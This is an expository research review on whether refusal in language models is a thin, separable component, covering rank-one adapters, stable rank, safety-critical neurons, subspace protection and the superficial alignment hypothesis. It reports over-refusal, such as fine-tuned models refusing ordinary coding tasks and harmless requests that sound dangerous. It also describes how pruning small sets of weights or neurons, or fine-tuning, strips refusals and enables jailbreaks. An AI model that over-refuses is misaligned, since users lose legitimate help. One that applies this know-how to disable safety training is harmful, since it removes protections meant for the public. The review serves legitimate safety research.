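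Even less was enough for the largest model. Each MLP has three matrices, and adapting just one of them, the "up projection", worked about as well as adapting all three. Restricting the adapters further, to 16 middle layers out of 48, did not reduce performance on mathematics and science and reduced it only slightly on coding. Early or late layers worked less well, which fits the finding by Arditi and colleagues that the most effective refusal directions come from around the middle of a model. At the matrix size above, 16 rank-one changes amount to about 242,000 numbers, which fit in a half-megabyte file.

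This experiment tests a narrow kind of safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test jailbreaks, and they trained the models to refuse in one fixed way. So a rank-one weight change is enough to make a model refuse openly harmful requests, but that may be the easiest part of safety fine-tuning.

Some of the damage from full fine-tuning may also be refusal rather than lost ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that a fully fine-tuned model often refused ordinary coding tasks unless the test supplied the opening words of an answer. A refusal counts as a wrong answer on a coding test, but the model may still be able to write the code, much as the models in the counting experiments could still count a's. Accuracy scores alone don't show whether a model refused or lost the ability.

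### Stable rank

Full fine-tuning achieves the same refusals with a very different change to the weights. Any ΔW can be broken down into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Ordinary rank counts every direction whose strength isn't zero, however faint, so full fine-tuning nearly always scores close to the maximum. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) found this in two published instruction-tuned models, where almost every matrix had changed at full or nearly full rank. Stable rank gives the faint directions less weight:

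stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value. A matrix with ten equally strong directions has a stable rank of 10. A matrix with one direction of strength 10 and 99 of strength 1 has an ordinary rank of 100 but a stable rank of 1.99, because each weaker direction adds only 0.01.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman fully fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model on refusals and found that the weight changes in most layers had stable ranks of about 40 to 100. The strongest direction in a typical matrix therefore made up only 1% to 2.5% of the change by squared size, whereas a rank-one adapter's entire change lies in a single direction.

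The adapter result shows that a tiny weight change can be enough for refusal. But measured by stable rank, the change that developers get from ordinary full fine-tuning is not thin. The first premise of the thin-module argument, that safety fine-tuning changes little in the base model, is about what training actually does, so a rank-one adapter is weak support for it. The adapter result is more relevant to someone deciding whether to build a module from scratch.

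Biderman and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction for programming in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. When they trained all the weights of Llama-2 7B on code, the weight changes had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. They caution that this "does not rule out the possibility of low-rank solutions" and shows only that full fine-tuning doesn't usually produce them.

A high stable rank may overstate how much of the change matters. Suppose refusal depends on one direction of strength 1, and training also adds useless changes of strength 0.15 in 4,000 other directions. The stable rank is then 1 + 4,000 × 0.0225 = 91, although only one direction matters. Something like this is possible, because Biderman and colleagues produced a similar spread of singular values by adding a little random noise to a matrix. The spread also isn't specific to safety training. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*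 (2024) reports that fully fine-tuning RoBERTa, a much smaller model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another gave changes with an "effective rank", a related measure, above 400.

One test would be to keep only the strongest directions of the weight change from full fine-tuning, then check whether the model still refuses and regains its reasoning ability. If it did both, full fine-tuning would have been adding a thin refusal mechanism along with many unnecessary changes that harm reasoning. That result would also help researchers who try to locate the safety weights in a finished model.

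A low-rank change to the weights can still be large. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* measured the overall size of the changes from refusal training and found that in most layers LoRA moved the weights further than full fine-tuning did. In the reinforcement learning runs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved them only about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did. So rank limits how many directions a change can use, but the size of the change depends on the training.

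### Why extra directions might do damage

Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a theory of why the extra directions matter, based on a much simpler model, a single matrix that turns inputs into outputs. The matrix starts out perfect at an old task, which stands for reasoning, and then learns a new one, which stands for refusal. The two tasks depend on perpendicular parts of the input. Inputs for the new task also contain a little noise in the part that the old task uses, but the correct output doesn't depend on that noise.

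Full fine-tuning keeps correcting the matrix until the noise no longer affects its output. This requires removing the matrix's response to that part of the input, which erases the old task.

An adapter of rank r can change only r directions. It uses them first for the new task, because that reduces its errors most. If the new task needs fewer than r, the adapter uses the spare ones to erase the strongest directions of the old task. The resulting loss on the old task is at most about

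C × (spare directions) / (stable rank of the old task)

where C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the old task entirely. With two spare directions and an old task of stable rank 100, the loss is at most 2% of C. If the old task has a stable rank of 4, it can be half of C. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability worth protecting is spread over many directions.

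The theory explains why rank one did so well, but it isn't evidence that refusal and reasoning are separable in a real model, because it assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular parts of the input, which is a large part of what separability would require. Its result about full fine-tuning also assumes that training continues until no error is left to correct, but the experiments stopped after five passes through the data.

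The theory predicts that LoRA should lose its advantage if the model's old ability is simple. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an assistant not trained in long reasoning, and measured its utility on three tests of language understanding. LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off between safety and utility. They take this to support the theory, because following instructions is intuitively less complex than reasoning and so probably involves fewer dimensions.

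The support for this explanation is weak because it relies on intuition about the number of dimensions, not on a measurement. The model is also far smaller than the other three, so its size could be the cause. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* found the opposite in larger instruction-tuned models. Full fine-tuning on refusals alone cut the knowledge score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 54.5 to 9.3, while a LoRA adapter left it at 53.5. On one test, full fine-tuning reduced the jailbreak success rate from 18.3% to 0.05%, and the adapter reduced it to 0.45%. For Mistral-7B, the knowledge score fell from 56.8 to 6.3 with full fine-tuning and to 53.4 with the adapter. So LoRA can keep its advantage on instruction-tuned models, and the failure may be specific to very small models or to the tests used.

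### Other ways to avoid the loss

Better training data can also reduce the loss of reasoning without any limit on rank, which weakens the case that too many directions cause the loss. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) blame the training data, which usually comes from another model and reads unlike anything the target model would write. They had s1.1-7B rewrite the DirectRefusal answers in its own words and then fine-tuned all its weights on the result. Reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.7%, compared with 18.5% after training on the original answers, so the rewritten answers avoided about three-quarters of the loss. The average share of safe replies was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for the original answers.

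Sun and colleagues adjust the training steps instead. At every step they compute the change that would most improve safety, g, and the change that would most improve reasoning, h. If the two conflict, meaning that g · h is negative, they replace g with

g − (g · h / h · h) h

This subtracts the part of the safety step that would harm reasoning, just as Arditi and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction from a model's activations. Combined with reinforcement learning on both safety and reasoning problems, the method improved safety without reducing general reasoning in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The safety tax now looks more like a result of careless training than an inevitable sacrifice, although *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* still defined it as one in 2025. The tax is therefore weaker evidence that refusal needs a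 separate low-rank component.

Training a low-rank adapter also doesn't guarantee refusal. Xie and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter on the original DirectRefusal data, with a learning rate one-fifth of the one Xue and Mirzasoleiman used, and the share of safe replies stayed at 38.3%. With the rewritten data, the same settings raised it to 98.7%, so a rank-16 change can be enough for refusal, but training on the original data didn't produce it.

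Refusal is also thin in that it takes very little data to teach. Training on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the share of safe replies from 38.3% to 89.3%. But the model then answered only 51.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, all of which it had answered before. Using 1,000 such examples didn't help (49.8%). Another dataset, R1-ACT, teaches the model to assess each request before answering and includes harmless requests. After training on ten of its harmful examples, the model answered 43.8% of the harmless set, and the full 959 examples raised this to 81.2%. A few examples can teach a model to refuse, but it needs more varied ones to learn which requests to refuse.

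## Whether safety weights can be separated from the rest

A rank-one adapter can make a model refuse, but when developers train all the weights, refusal gets mixed in with everything else the model does. Anyone who wants to treat the result as a module then has to find the safety part. Some researchers look for weights whose deletion stops refusals (the removal test). Others look for weights or directions they can hold fixed so that refusals survive later training (the protection test). Deletion has worked much better than holding weights or directions fixed.

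### Weights that matter only for refusal

To refuse a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the sentence, recognise the crime and write a polite reply. It needs most of these skills for harmless requests too. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, therefore looked for weights in Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat that matter for refusing and for little else. They gave every weight w a score:

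importance = | w × ∂L/∂w |

Here L is the model's loss on a set of example replies, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which that loss changes with the weight w. The product of w and this rate estimates how much setting the weight to zero would change the loss. The team computed one score on refusals of harmful requests and another on answers to ordinary requests.

To find safety weights, Wei and colleagues took the weights that ranked high for refusals and dropped those that also ranked high for ordinary answers. Suppose weight A has an importance score of 0.9 for refusals and 0.8 for ordinary answers, while weight B scores 0.6 and 0.05. A matters more for refusing, but deleting it would also damage ordinary answers, so B is the better candidate.

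Without this subtraction, deleting the top-scoring safety weights lowered the smaller model's average accuracy on six language tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tests offer two answers per question and three offer four. The weights that matter most for refusing are therefore also essential to the model's general language ability.

With the subtraction, deleting 2.4% of the weights raised the share of harmful requests that the smaller model answered from zero to 92%. Accuracy fell to 0.51, which removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, though Wei and colleagues describe utility as largely unaffected. They counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, so some of the 92% may be confused replies rather than useful ones.

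The team then ran a similar test on ranks instead of individual weights, removing directions that matter for refusals but lie at right angles to those that matter for ordinary answers. Fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix were enough, hence their figure of 2.5%. After changing at most six ranks per matrix, the smaller model answered 71% of harmful requests with its accuracy still at 0.58. Safety was harder to separate from accuracy in the larger model. Versions that kept its accuracy at 0.60 or above answered only 30% to 41% of harmful requests, and the version that answered 91% had an accuracy of 0.52.

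Even smaller deletions can cause damage that doesn't show up in ordinary tests. After losing less than 1% of its weights, the larger model still refused most plain requests. But text optimised to defeat refusals, which had never worked on the intact model, succeeded 82% to 92% of the time.

### Four kinds of neuron

Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, ran the removal test on whole neurons and on more models. They reason that a model able to carry out a harmful request must already have the necessary knowledge, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing, and to give it a few stock refusals. They treat this choice as a yes-or-no classification and infer that a small number of neurons should be enough for it.

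That inference is shaky because a simple decision can depend on a lot of processing, as with the off switches discussed earlier. The removal test is better evidence.

Li and Kim scored neurons by how much their activations vary on safety data and on utility data, then sorted them into four groups. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1.3% of the neurons were critical only for safety, 13.3% were critical only for utility and 14.9% were redundant. The remaining 70.6%, which they call complex, contributed to both.

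Removing the 1.3% raised the share of harmful requests that the Llama-2 model answered from 18% to 84%, while average accuracy on the same six tests fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing 1.4% raised the share from 29% to 93%, and in Mistral-7B-Instruct, removing 2% raised it from 17% to 91%. Accuracy fell by about three or four points in both models. But with a system prompt, the Llama-2 model answered only 19% of harmful requests after the removal. Arditi and colleagues found that a system prompt had the same effect when they suppressed the refusal direction in Llama-2 models.

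Wei and colleagues found that safety and utility overlap more in each layer's attention part, which moves information between tokens, than in its MLP. Li and Kim found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where they classed 96% of the attention units as complex, compared with about 70% of the MLP units.

Li and Kim also compared the chat model with its base model to see where the safety-critical neurons came from. About nine-tenths had already been useful in the base model, and about a tenth had been redundant. So post-training mostly repurposed neurons that were already in use, whereas an add-on would presumably have used redundant ones.

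### Safety patches at right angles

With a LoRA adapter, developers don't have to search for the safety weights, because the adapter's changes are in a separate file. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* found that adapters trained only on refusals barely harm other skills. It also tested whether developers can keep adding to them, by introducing new kinds of jailbreak in three rounds. On one test, LoRA training cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful replies from 24.6% to 10.7%, then 3.0%, then 0.4%, while its knowledge score fell from 54.5 to 53.7. Training all the weights with DPO over the same rounds left the rate at 10.9% and lowered the knowledge score to 44.7.

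*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* explains this with geometry. It ranks the input directions of each weight matrix by their singular values. If an adapter responds to directions at right angles to those the original matrix uses, the two should not interfere. Among the eight strongest directions of each, the largest cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Adapters trained on finance or programming overlapped more with the original matrix than the safety adapter did, and harmed general performance more.

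The low figure for LoRA is less impressive than it looks, because a random update would overlap with the strongest directions about as little as the adapter does. Two unrelated sets of eight directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would rarely have a cosine above 0.07, even taking the largest value over all the matrices in a model. The comparison also leaves out the other 4,000 or so directions. The original matrix responds at least weakly to most of them, so no adapter can be at right angles to everything the matrix does.

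The high figure for full fine-tuning is more informative because it indicates that training all the weights changes how the model handles its strongest inputs. The paper's best evidence of separation is that the safety adapter shifted activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts, and more on jailbreaks.

### Looking for a safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters for a separate safety region and found none. For each model, they subtracted the base weights from the aligned weights and took the strongest directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They built a second kind of candidate by fine-tuning some of the base models only on safe answers.

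They next fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. They kept only the part of each weight update that lay inside the candidate subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain a larger share of the harmful update than of the mathematics update. It contained about the same share of both, and no more than a random subspace of the same dimension did.

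The candidate directions did have stronger effects than random ones. The table gives results for Llama-2 7B when the researchers kept half of the directions. Harmfulness is the average grade, from 1 (harmless) to 5, that another model gave the replies.

| Part of the update kept | Accuracy after mathematics training | Harmfulness after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 20% | 1.74 |
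| Strongest half of the alignment directions | 26% | 2.61 |
| Random half of the same directions | 25% | 2.09 |
| Half of a set of random directions | 25% | 2.15 |
| All | 30% | 3.41 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions amplify whatever a model is learning, good or bad. But in this model they amplify harm considerably more than gains in mathematics. The strongest half of the directions preserves 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% to 25% for the random choices. For mathematics, it preserves 60% of the gain, compared with 50% for the random choices. The two smaller Qwen models show the same tendency. These directions are clearly not specific to safety, but they may be somewhat more important for it.

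The second experiment was closer to what a defender would want to do. Ponkshe and colleagues trained the models on a mixture of about four parts mathematics to one part harmful answers, then tried to filter out the harm by removing the candidate subspace from the update. In Llama-2 7B, discarding half of the directions lowered harmfulness from 3.08 to 2.15 and mathematics accuracy from 30% to 25%. Discarding half of a random set gave the same two figures, so the alignment directions filtered out harm no better than random ones.

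They also measured how far the strongest directions of different updates overlap:

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the k₁ and k₂ strongest directions of the two updates, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, but this measure ignores the sign of a change, so a shared safety region should make these two updates overlap the most. This pair did not have the largest overlap in any layer of any model, and the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update.

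Differences in training may explain part of that result. One team trained the harmful and mathematics updates from the same starting point with the same settings, while Meta and Alibaba produced the alignment updates with their own methods. But these differences can't explain all of it, because when the team did the safety training itself, the safety update still overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one.

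However, that homemade safety training was weak. It lowered the Llama-2 7B base model's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's assistant scored 1.74, so the update may not have contained much safety-related change to find.

In a last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues found that activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from mathematics prompts. This is compatible with the work on refusal directions, despite seeming to contradict it, because two sets of activations can span the same directions and still be distinguishable. Suppose activations from harmful and harmless prompts vary along the same 100 directions and differ only in one further entry, which is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Both sets then span the same 101 directions, so their overlap is 1, but the sign of the last entry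 always distinguishes them.

### Why the results differ

Wei and colleagues searched for the part of the model that only refusal needs, excluding anything that general ability also uses. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the strongest part of the alignment update, most of which is probably shared with general ability. Their results agree where they overlap. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights most important for refusal without first excluding the shared ones, they severely degraded the model, as one would expect if safety is entangled with general ability.

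Li and Kim report that Llama-2-7B-Chat has more than 50 neurons that serve both safety and utility for every neuron critical only for safety. Refusal therefore seems to depend on many shared neurons and a small number of safety-only ones. The removal test succeeds because damaging the safety-only neurons is enough to stop refusals.

The studies also measure different things. Deleting weights shows which ones a finished model needs in order to refuse, while projecting updates shows what further training would change. Further training might stop refusals by changing only the weights that safety shares with other abilities, and a defence built around the weights used only for safety would not prevent this.

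### Protecting a fixed subspace

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) protected a fixed subspace, and the method worked without stopping the model from learning. That result might not be expected if no subspace belongs to safety alone. They had noticed that fine-tuning Llama-2-chat-7B with ordinary LoRA on harmless data changed its activations on harmful prompts. A classifier trained on the original activations lost more than 10% of its accuracy at every layer. The information it relied on may have shifted rather than disappeared, since the harm detector that Zhang and colleagues built kept working after fine-tuning.

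An ordinary adapter adds BAx to a layer's output for input x. SaLoRA passes this addition through a fixed matrix C first. Leaving aside a correction for the adapter's starting values, the output is

Wx + CBAx, with C = I − UUᵀ

The matrix I leaves its input unchanged, and U holds the 32 directions in which the layer's output is strongest on about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies. Multiplying by C removes the part of the adapter's output that lies along those directions. Arditi and colleagues used the same subtraction to suppress the refusal direction.

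After training on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, Llama-2-chat-7B gave harmful replies to 23.7% of test prompts with a plain rank-16 adapter and to 3.5% with SaLoRA. In a separate experiment on commonsense reasoning, SaLoRA averaged 62.9% accuracy, compared with 59.2% for plain LoRA. But SaLoRA needed a starting point computed from the training data, and without one it did worse than plain LoRA. The constraint probably hinders learning, and the better starting point makes up for it.

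SaLoRA derives its safety subspace from activations on harmful prompts, not from weight updates as Ponkshe and colleagues say, so their projection experiments don't test it directly. The experiments are closer to Safe LoRA, a rival method that uses the difference between the chat and base weights. In the same comparison, Safe LoRA reduced harmful replies only to 15.7%, which fits their pessimism about separating safety weights. SaLoRA also applies its constraint during training, so the adapter can learn the task in the remaining directions, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues remove directions from a finished update.

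SaLoRA's 32 directions are almost certainly not exclusive to safety, and its success doesn't require them to be. When Wei and colleagues removed just the one rank most important for refusals from each matrix, accuracy fell to 0.38, which is close to guessing. SaLoRA keeps such directions and stops the adapter from writing to them. A developer can protect a shared component this way as long as the model can learn the new task without changing it. Successfully protecting a component is therefore weak evidence that it is separate.

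SaLoRA's main experiments used harmless training data and drew their test prompts from the same collection as the prompts used to compute U. Training on harmful examples would be a harder test of the method, and someone doing so could also leave C out.

### The dispute over freezing

Freezing weights is the most direct way to protect them, but the published conclusions about it conflict. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores in Llama-2-7B-chat and then fine-tuned the rest on a few examples from Alpaca. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model answered afterwards.

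| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped noticeably only when fine-tuning used ten examples and a large part of the model was frozen. With 100 examples, even freezing two-thirds of the weights made little difference.

Li and Kim report that freezing the safety-critical neurons and the top 6% of the complex ones, about 7% of the model, preserved safety through training on all 52,000 examples in Alpaca. They attribute this to choosing whole neurons instead of individual weights and to searching the entire model at once instead of layer by layer.

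More importantly, the attacks differed in strength. Both teams used the same model, training data from Alpaca and harmful requests from the same benchmark, and both counted replies without refusal phrases as harmful. Yet with nothing frozen, training on 100 examples raised the rate of harmful replies to 94% for Wei and colleagues, while training on all of Alpaca raised it only to 5.3% for Li and Kim. The amount of data can't explain the weaker effect, so something else must have differed, perhaps the learning rate or the format of the prompts. Li and Kim therefore didn't test their freezing method against the kind of damage that defeated the earlier one.

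Some of their other experiments did involve heavy damage. The next table shows how much of the rise in harmful replies freezing prevented, calculated from their published rates. The last column covers freezing all the safety-critical and complex neurons, which make up about 72% of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Model and training data | Harmful replies, nothing frozen | Rise prevented, small part frozen | Rise prevented, most frozen |
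|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 5.3% | 46% | 63% |
| Llama-2, mathematics | 5.4% | 67% | 70% |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 11.9% | 71% | 77% |
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 14.2% | 24% | 26% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 61.2% | 16% | 35% |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 89.6% | 21% | 23% |
| Mistral, mathematics | 97.3% | 30% | 38% |

Dolly is another collection of ordinary instructions. Freezing prevented about half to three-quarters of the rise where the damage was slight, but at most 38% where it was severe. Damage may not explain all of this difference, because the models differ in other ways. Mistral was much less safe to begin with, and Li and Kim also froze the first 12 layers of Llama-3 to save computation.

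The results from Wei and colleagues follow the same pattern within a single model. Freezing 67% of the weights prevented 57% of the rise when the model was fine-tuned on 10 examples, but only 5% with 100 examples. So the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, freezing weights slows the loss of refusals but doesn't stop it when training is strong enough.

A real difference may remain when only a small part of the model is frozen. Wei and colleagues found that freezing 9.6% of the weights gave almost no protection, even with ten examples, while Li and Kim roughly halved the rise by freezing 7% of the neurons. Freezing whole neurons may work better, or Li and Kim's weaker attack may explain this difference too. Testing both selection methods under both attacks would show which explanation is right.

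Li and Kim compared their method with an earlier one that also selects neurons. The earlier method looks for the smallest set whose removal destroys safety, which is about 0.4% of the neurons. Freezing that set left the rate of harmful replies at 5.2%, compared with 5.3% without protection. Their explanation is that sustaining refusal takes more neurons than the minimum that must be removed to break it.

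For example, suppose a frozen neuron triggers a refusal whenever it receives a harm signal above 0.5, and harmful requests normally produce a signal of 0.8. If training changes earlier layers so that these requests produce only 0.4, the neuron no longer triggers a refusal, although its own weights haven't changed. Training could also leave the signal unchanged and strengthen the tendency to comply elsewhere in the model. Wei and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

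LoRA is the extreme case because it freezes every original weight. Li and Kim cite a measurement in which Llama-2-7B-Chat gave extremely harmful replies to 25.2% of requests after LoRA training on Alpaca. In their own runs, the figure was 16.1% after full fine-tuning. LoRA left the original safety weights unchanged, but the adapter's additions overrode their effect.

### Removable but not protectable?

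"Removable but not protectable" is a tempting description of these results. The table sets each study against the two tests.

| Study | Removal | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Passes, with some loss of accuracy | Fails beyond about ten training examples |
| Li and Kim | Passes, with a smaller loss | Partial, and weaker when the damage is severe |
| *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* | Passes by design, since the adapter is a separate file | Not tested against later training on other tasks |
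| Ponkshe and colleagues | Not tested on refusals | Fails, since no subspace filtered out harm selectively |
| SaLoRA | Not tested | Mostly passes with harmless training data |

The description fits Wei and colleagues' results well, but "not protectable" is too strong for the other studies. SaLoRA preserved most refusals during harmless training, and Qi and colleagues' constraint on the first five tokens kept working even during training on harmful examples. Both methods restrict how training can change the model's activations or outputs, whereas the clearest failures came from freezing selected weights. Refusal can therefore be protected to some extent, as long as whoever runs the training cooperates.

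The removal results also support the thin-module argument less than they appear to. The 1.3% of neurons that Li and Kim removed could be a complete safety module or only a switch for safety mechanisms elsewhere in the model, and the removal test cannot distinguish the two. Assuming that these neurons are the whole module would be an example of the off-switch fallacy.

To tell these apart, researchers could put the isolated part into a model that doesn't refuse and see whether that model starts refusing. Li and Kim describe a similar experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which patching the activations of about 5% of a model's neurons restored most of its safety. That is roughly four times the share that Li and Kim had to remove to stop refusals. The result doesn't show that the 5% can work on their own, because activations copied from a safe model already contain the results of that model's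 earlier layers.

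## Whether post-training beyond refusal is equally thin

Besides refusal, post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, and developers hope that it also makes the model honest and gives it good judgement. If all of this were as thin as refusal, fine-tuning as a whole could count as a small add-on. Researchers have debated a similar claim since 2023.

### A thousand examples

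In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 examples, without preference training. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote or selected the other 250 themselves. The resulting model, also called LIMA, led them to propose the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. Li and Kim's hypothesis about refusal applies this idea to safety.

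Human judges compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA equal to or better than GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than an OpenAI model trained with human feedback in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. It could hold a conversation even though its training data contained none.

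These comparisons show which answers people like. They are a good test for a travel itinerary or parenting advice, where a base model can already produce the content and only the presentation needs to improve, but a poor test of whether more training would have made the model better at something difficult.

### Which tokens change

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) directly measured how post-training changes a model's choice of tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave its base model the same preceding text and checked where the chat model's token ranked among the base model's predictions. That token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

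The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "However", "Thank" and the start of "Remember", and words of apology and refusal. The base model would usually have chosen the same words for the factual content of an answer. The differences were also largest at the start of a reply, as Qi and colleagues found for harmful requests, so this pattern isn't specific to safety training.

High agreement at each position doesn't mean that the base model could write the answer on its own, because the base model was always given what the assistant had written up to that point. If matches at different positions were independent, a base model that agreed 77.7% of the time would match the assistant for ten tokens in a row only 8% of the time. Many mismatches are harmless, such as an added "However", but a single different token in a calculation can ruin everything after it, and the agreement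 rate counts both kinds equally.

A better test is to let the base model answer with only a prompt to help it. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, uses a 1,011-token prompt with general instructions and three example answers in the style of an assistant. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety.

| Base model | URIAL prompt | Fine-tuned assistant |
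|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Prompting with URIAL beat the developers' own fine-tuning for the two stronger base models. It also helped base models handle openly harmful requests. The safety score of Llama-2-7B rose from 1.57 with a bare template to 4.29 with three examples and 4.97 with eight. But Lin and colleagues expect that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still need fine-tuning, and the open models they tested were weak at coding and mathematics with or without URIAL.

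### When more training keeps helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the abilities that the earlier studies had mostly left out. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps. Performance P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as

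P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. A curve like this can't continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, but it hadn't levelled off after a few hundred examples as the hypothesis seems to predict.

They also sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as Zhou and colleagues would expect, but reasoning mistakes kept declining as the training data grew.

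In one comparison, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. But GPT-4o judged the LIMA version's answers better 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's better 0.24% of the time. Since a pleasant style can evidently outweigh a wrong answer, preference tests are weaker support for the hypothesis, at least where answers can be right or wrong.

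Another experiment separates style from skill more directly. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after the model's pretraining and asked questions that required combining an event with another fact. The prompt included the relevant event, so the model didn't have to recall it. The base model answered 34% of these questions correctly. After fine-tuning on the LIMA examples it answered 48% correctly, and after fine-tuning on older multi-step questions it answered 71% correctly. So learning to behave like an assistant accounted for only 14 of the 37 percentage points of improvement.

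They conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". That seems a fair judgment of the claim that a few examples are enough. It is less clear that post-training creates the missing ability, because a base model might already contain a method for solving such problems but use it unreliably. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) addresses how much of alignment is superficial, but any answer depends on how "superficial" is defined.

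### The shortest program that does the job

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace "knowledge" and "superficial" with something they can measure in bits. A task T consists of inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at a score δ is the length of the shortest computer program that scores at least δ:

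C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems with no outside help would presumably have to be very long, since it has to understand English as well as do arithmetic. The conditional version allows the program to use the weights θ of a language model without counting their length:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, given θ, ≥ δ }

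The difference between the two numbers is the information the model contains about the task. On this account, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, for many useful tasks, the first number is large and the second is small. The hypothesis leaves open how small the second number must be and what score counts as good, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot length against score instead of choosing a threshold.

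No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so they look for short ones in three ways.

- A program can contain a prompt, which it puts in front of every question. URIAL is one example.
- It can contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering.
- It can contain the finished weights of an adapter. One variant also learns how many directions and how much numerical precision each part of the adapter needs.

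They use the language model to compress prompts and examples. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so one with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Text to which the model assigns high probability therefore adds little to the length. The length excludes the code of standard software libraries and the computation needed to run the program.

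Measuring program length puts the earlier arguments on one scale. Zhou and colleagues had pointed to how few training examples are needed, Lin and colleagues to how much a prompt can do, and others to how few weights need to change. Each had found a different kind of short program. Prompts worked best at the shortest lengths, training examples at intermediate lengths, and adapters when longer programs were allowed.

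A short program is not necessarily thin by the other measures. For example, running a program that contains 100 compressed examples may change every weight in the model at nearly full rank.

### From kilobytes to gigabytes

The programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for adapting base models were often tiny. They tested three models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and following instructions. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale.

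This answers part of the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues. How much training a task needs depends on the target score. Most of Olmo3-32B's improvement came from the first 545 bytes, and the next 150 kilobytes added only six points. Much longer programs hardly improved on that.

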